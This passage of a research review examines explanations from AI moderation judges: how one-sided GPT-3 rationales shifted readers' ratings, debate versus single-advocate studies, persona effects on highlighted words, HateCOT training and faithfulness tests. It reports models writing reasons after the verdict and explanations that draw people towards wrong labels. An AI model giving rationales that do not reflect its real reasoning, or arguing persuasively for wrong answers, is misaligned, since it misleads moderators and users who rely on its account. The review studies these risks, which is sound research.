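Direct arguments for the wrong label moved the ratings by 0.4 to 0.5 points in the wrong direction. Step-by-step arguments for the wrong label had no significant effect, while those for the right label moved the ratings by more than 0.4 points in the right direction. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had to use convoluted reasoning to defend a wrong label, and that readers may have found this reasoning unsound.

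The paper also reports that explanations led readers to misclassify about 20% of tweets, but this figure is less reliable. The paper counts a tweet as misclassified if the majority label from three readers who saw the explanation differed from the majority label from three who did not. Two groups of three would sometimes disagree even if neither saw an explanation, especially about tweets that had divided the original annotators.

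The researchers recommend showing arguments for both labels, which mostly stopped readers from being misled but didn't help them much. Without an explanation, readers rated hateful tweets 0.80 points above harmless ones. When readers saw both arguments, the gap was 0.83 for direct arguments and 0.98 for step-by-step ones. The longer, step-by-step version averaged 173 words, and 69 of its 300 readers did not scroll to the end.

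The context-only explanations produced the largest gap, 1.23 points, even though readers had rated them the least persuasive. But they also led the majority to call some hateful tweets harmless, so they were not clearly the most useful. Readers' ratings of an explanation are evidently a poor guide to how it affects their decisions.

### Newer studies with users and moderators

GPT-3 is long out of date, and none of the newer studies below repeats the experiment with a current model. The closest is *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), which studied how people report illegal posts. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to accept such reports, and users have to give reasons for them. The study had 450 people in Germany review a simulated feed with two illegal posts and choose the legal provision each one violated.

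One group saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale. Another saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. A third had no AI help. In both AI groups, the researchers designed the help to favour the right provision for one post and a wrong one for the other.

| Type of help | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
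| One suggestion with a rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The difference when the AI was right could be due to chance. Taken at face value, both rows together imply that the single suggestion would produce more correct reports only if the AI were right more than about 86% of the time. Decisions with the single suggestion were faster, with a median of 204 seconds compared with 236. The most damaging errors were those where the AI favoured a plausible provision close to the right one.

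Trained raters found no reliable difference between the three groups in the explanations participants wrote for their own reports, even where decisions were better. The accuracy tests compared only the two kinds of AI help, so they don't show whether either was better than no AI help.

This result supports Wang and colleagues' warning about one-sided explanations. But because Sekwenz and colleagues inserted the errors deliberately, their study shows how people respond to misleading explanations, not how often current models produce them. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) reports a similar risk in a related task, judging the political leaning of news. Explanations from GPT-4 made the 124 participants more confident and more consistent with one another, but also drew them towards GPT-4's labels when these differed from the reference labels.

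#### Professional moderators

People who know a policy well may be harder to mislead. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested explanations with 25 professional moderators at Snapchat, each of whom judged 2,400 posts. The moderators saw no explanation for a third of the posts, a generic explanation for another third, and a structured explanation for the rest. The generic explanation only described the rule that the post supposedly broke, while the structured one marked the words that named the target and the words that attacked it.

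Structured explanations saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of their usual time, which adds up to about 18 minutes over 800 posts. Generic explanations saved no time, and most moderators said they looked at them only when in doubt. Neither kind significantly changed accuracy, even on harmless posts that the system had supposedly flagged or on hateful posts with a wrong explanation.

This makes the results from crowdworkers look less alarming for professional moderation, but the two kinds of study differ in other ways besides the readers' experience. The researchers took the Snapchat explanations from human annotations and edited them, rather than using a language model's, because the best available model was too unreliable. A label on a few words also contains less argument than a paragraph, so it may be less likely to mislead.

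#### Telling people what they missed

An explanation may be more useful if it adds information instead of defending a verdict. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to find cues in a text that an existing recommendation had missed. In their experiment, 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. They always saw a label from one demographic group of annotators, and the correct answer was the majority label from all annotators.

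With no further help, participants were right 49.8% of the time. Short cues from the trained model raised this to 60.9%. When participants instead saw a direct prediction from another model, which in theory carried at least as much information, accuracy was 48.2%. Cues from a method that didn't use the existing label didn't help either. A moderator who already has a classifier's verdict may therefore benefit more from a note on what the classifier missed than from a second verdict.

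### Debate transcripts and single rationales

A multi-agent system can show its whole debate to a moderator, who might then notice an objection that a single rationale would leave out. No study covered here has tested this with moderation decisions. The illegal-content study comes closest, but it used separate lists of arguments for and against, without rebuttals.

The best evidence from human readers concerns claims about little-known science and technology. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people chose between two statements before and after reading an exchange. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after an exchange with a single advocate.

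This is weaker evidence for debate than it seems. The debate group started about 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which are small enough that the 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance. The researchers also had the advocate argue for the false statement as often as the true one. A judge model's rationale normally defends the model's own verdict, which should be right more than half the time, so a single rationale would probably do better in practice than the advocate did.

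*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate was also better than a single advocate for assessing disputed factual claims about COVID-19. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that one-sided explanations made AI models more likely to accept wrong answers. On one set of puzzles, Gemini accepted 18.3% of wrong answers after a one-sided exchange and 8.3% after a debate. A moderator could also benefit from reading a debate, but would have to read several times as much text for every post.

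### Personas and highlighted words

Personas are another proposed way to improve explanations, since a group's members might point to different words as offensive. Yang and colleagues tested this as well as the labels in their study of 21 personas. They had each of the three models list the words behind its verdict, then compared the list with the words that HateXplain's annotators had highlighted.

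The overlap between the words people highlighted and the words a model listed was measured with a word-level F1 score. If people highlighted four words and a model listed six, including three of those four, precision would be 50%, recall 75% and F1 60%.

No persona significantly improved this score for any model, and several made it significantly worse. GPT-OSS-120B's word lists were about as good with a persona as without one, while those of Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B mostly got worse. However, 11 of the 21 personas significantly improved Mistral-Medium's labels.

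The two scores cover different posts, though Yang and colleagues call the result a trade-off. Of the 500 posts, 301 were normal and had no highlighted words, so only the other 199 counted towards the rationale score. Mistral's labels improved most on posts with no target group, which were mainly normal. The leniency that improved those labels could also have led the model to list fewer words on hateful posts.

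#### Agreement with demographic groups

HateXplain doesn't record who its annotators were, so Yang and colleagues compared personas with real groups on commonsense questions and film reviews, using words highlighted by annotators from six groups defined by age and ethnicity. Giving a model a persona did not bring its word lists closer to those of the matching group. With or without personas, the lists agreed best with those of older white annotators. The abstract concludes that personas fail to match their real counterparts, but this is based on tasks other than hate speech. Giorgi and colleagues did, however, find much the same for hate speech labels.

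#### Reasons written to fit the answer

The models' written reasoning suggests where some rationales come from. One post mocked white South Africans for looking "corporate" in their swimming costumes. With a right-wing persona, GPT-OSS classified the post as normal, then wrote that the answer had to include a list of words and proposed "white". With a persona who had no formal education, it analysed the post in ordinary prose and labelled it "offensive" before writing a version in character that began "I ain't never been to school much".

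In both cases the explanation followed the verdict, as the tests of guard models suggested it often does. One post can't show how common this is, but it shows why a moderator shouldn't treat a persona's explanation as evidence of how that kind of person reasons. Yang and colleagues caution that the listed words may not reflect what happened inside the model.

### Training on explanations

Developers can also train a model to explain its labels. *HateCOT* (Nghiem and Daumé, 2024), an early example for hate speech, is a dataset of 52,137 explanations of posts from eight older collections. GPT-3.5 was given each post with its label, the definitions of the labels and the human annotators' notes on the target or the reason. It expanded these into three short explanations per post, so the dataset covers only about 17,000 different posts. The method resembles the one used for GuardReasoner, but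 the annotators' notes tie the explanations to something a person saw in the post.

Training on HateCOT raised the F1 of Llama 2 7B by 10% to 26% on three new datasets. Smaller models did not benefit. The training also reduced the number of labels needed for a new task. On HateXplain, the best model trained on HateCOT reached an F1 of 0.64 after training on 768 further examples, compared with 0.72 for the same base model trained on all 12,088 without explanations. On a test with six types of implicit hate, it scored 0.56, compared with 0.38 for full training without explanations.

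These results support HateCOT as training data, but they don't isolate the effect of the explanations, because the trained models were also given thousands more labelled posts than the untrained ones. Most of the apparent gain from reasoning in guard models disappeared when Na trained them on the same examples without the reasoning.

Nghiem and Daumé also asked crowdworkers whether training had improved the explanations. For each of three models, the workers compared the explanations it gave for 50 posts before and after training, casting five votes per post. The trained version won 75.2% of the votes for COT-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, 56.4% for Llama 7B and 54.4% for Llama 13B. With 250 votes per model, the Llama 13B result is within the range of chance and the Llama 7B result is borderline.

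The researchers compared explanations only for posts on which both versions chose the same label, which makes the comparison of the writing fair but leaves out any effect on the verdict. In a second test, crowdworkers rated explanations from further-trained models slightly above 3.2 out of 5 for both persuasiveness and soundness. Nobody had to use the explanations to make a moderation decision, so the ratings don't show whether the explanations were useful.

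### What the usual measures miss

Having another model grade explanations takes little effort, and JailJudge used GPT-4 for this. The grader can detect when a reason contradicts its label or misquotes the post. But it has only the finished text, so it can't determine whether the stated reason produced the verdict. If the grader misinterprets a post in the same way as the judge, it will probably also approve the wrong explanation.

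More specific questions can make such grades easier to check. *HateXScore* (2026) scores four aspects of an explanation separately, including whether it identifies the right target group. Three people with moderation experience checked two of the aspects on a sample of 600 GPT-4o explanations. Separate scoring can reveal that an explanation names the wrong group, but an explanation can pass every check and still be unfaithful.

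Overlap with the words annotators highlighted has different gaps. In the invented post from the first section, which quotes a slur to condemn it, a model could highlight the slur whether it answered "safe" or "unsafe". The overlap would be the same, although only one explanation would be right. Calabrese and colleagues point out that implicit hate may have no particular words to highlight. Annotators also highlight nothing in harmless posts, so overlap can't be used to assess an explanation of why a post is acceptable, which users need when they appeal a wrongful removal.

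Human ratings of an explanation partly reflect its accuracy. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 people rated explanations of hate speech verdicts from Claude and Llama models. They scored the content lower when the verdict was wrong, even though the writing was fluent. Some also complained that explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was. But these raters had helped build the test set, so they may have been quicker to notice a wrong explanation than a moderator reading the post for the first time.

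A better test of faithfulness is to change the content that the judge gave as its reason and run the judge again. Ye and colleagues did something similar when they masked swear words to see whether the labels changed. If a judge's explanation for flagging a post is that it contains a threat, but the judge still flags the post without the threat, the explanation is at best incomplete.

To test whether explanations are useful, researchers have to compare people's decisions with and without them, and report results separately for cases where the model is wrong. If a model is wrong on 5% of posts, its explanations could mislead every reader on those posts and lower overall accuracy by at most five points.
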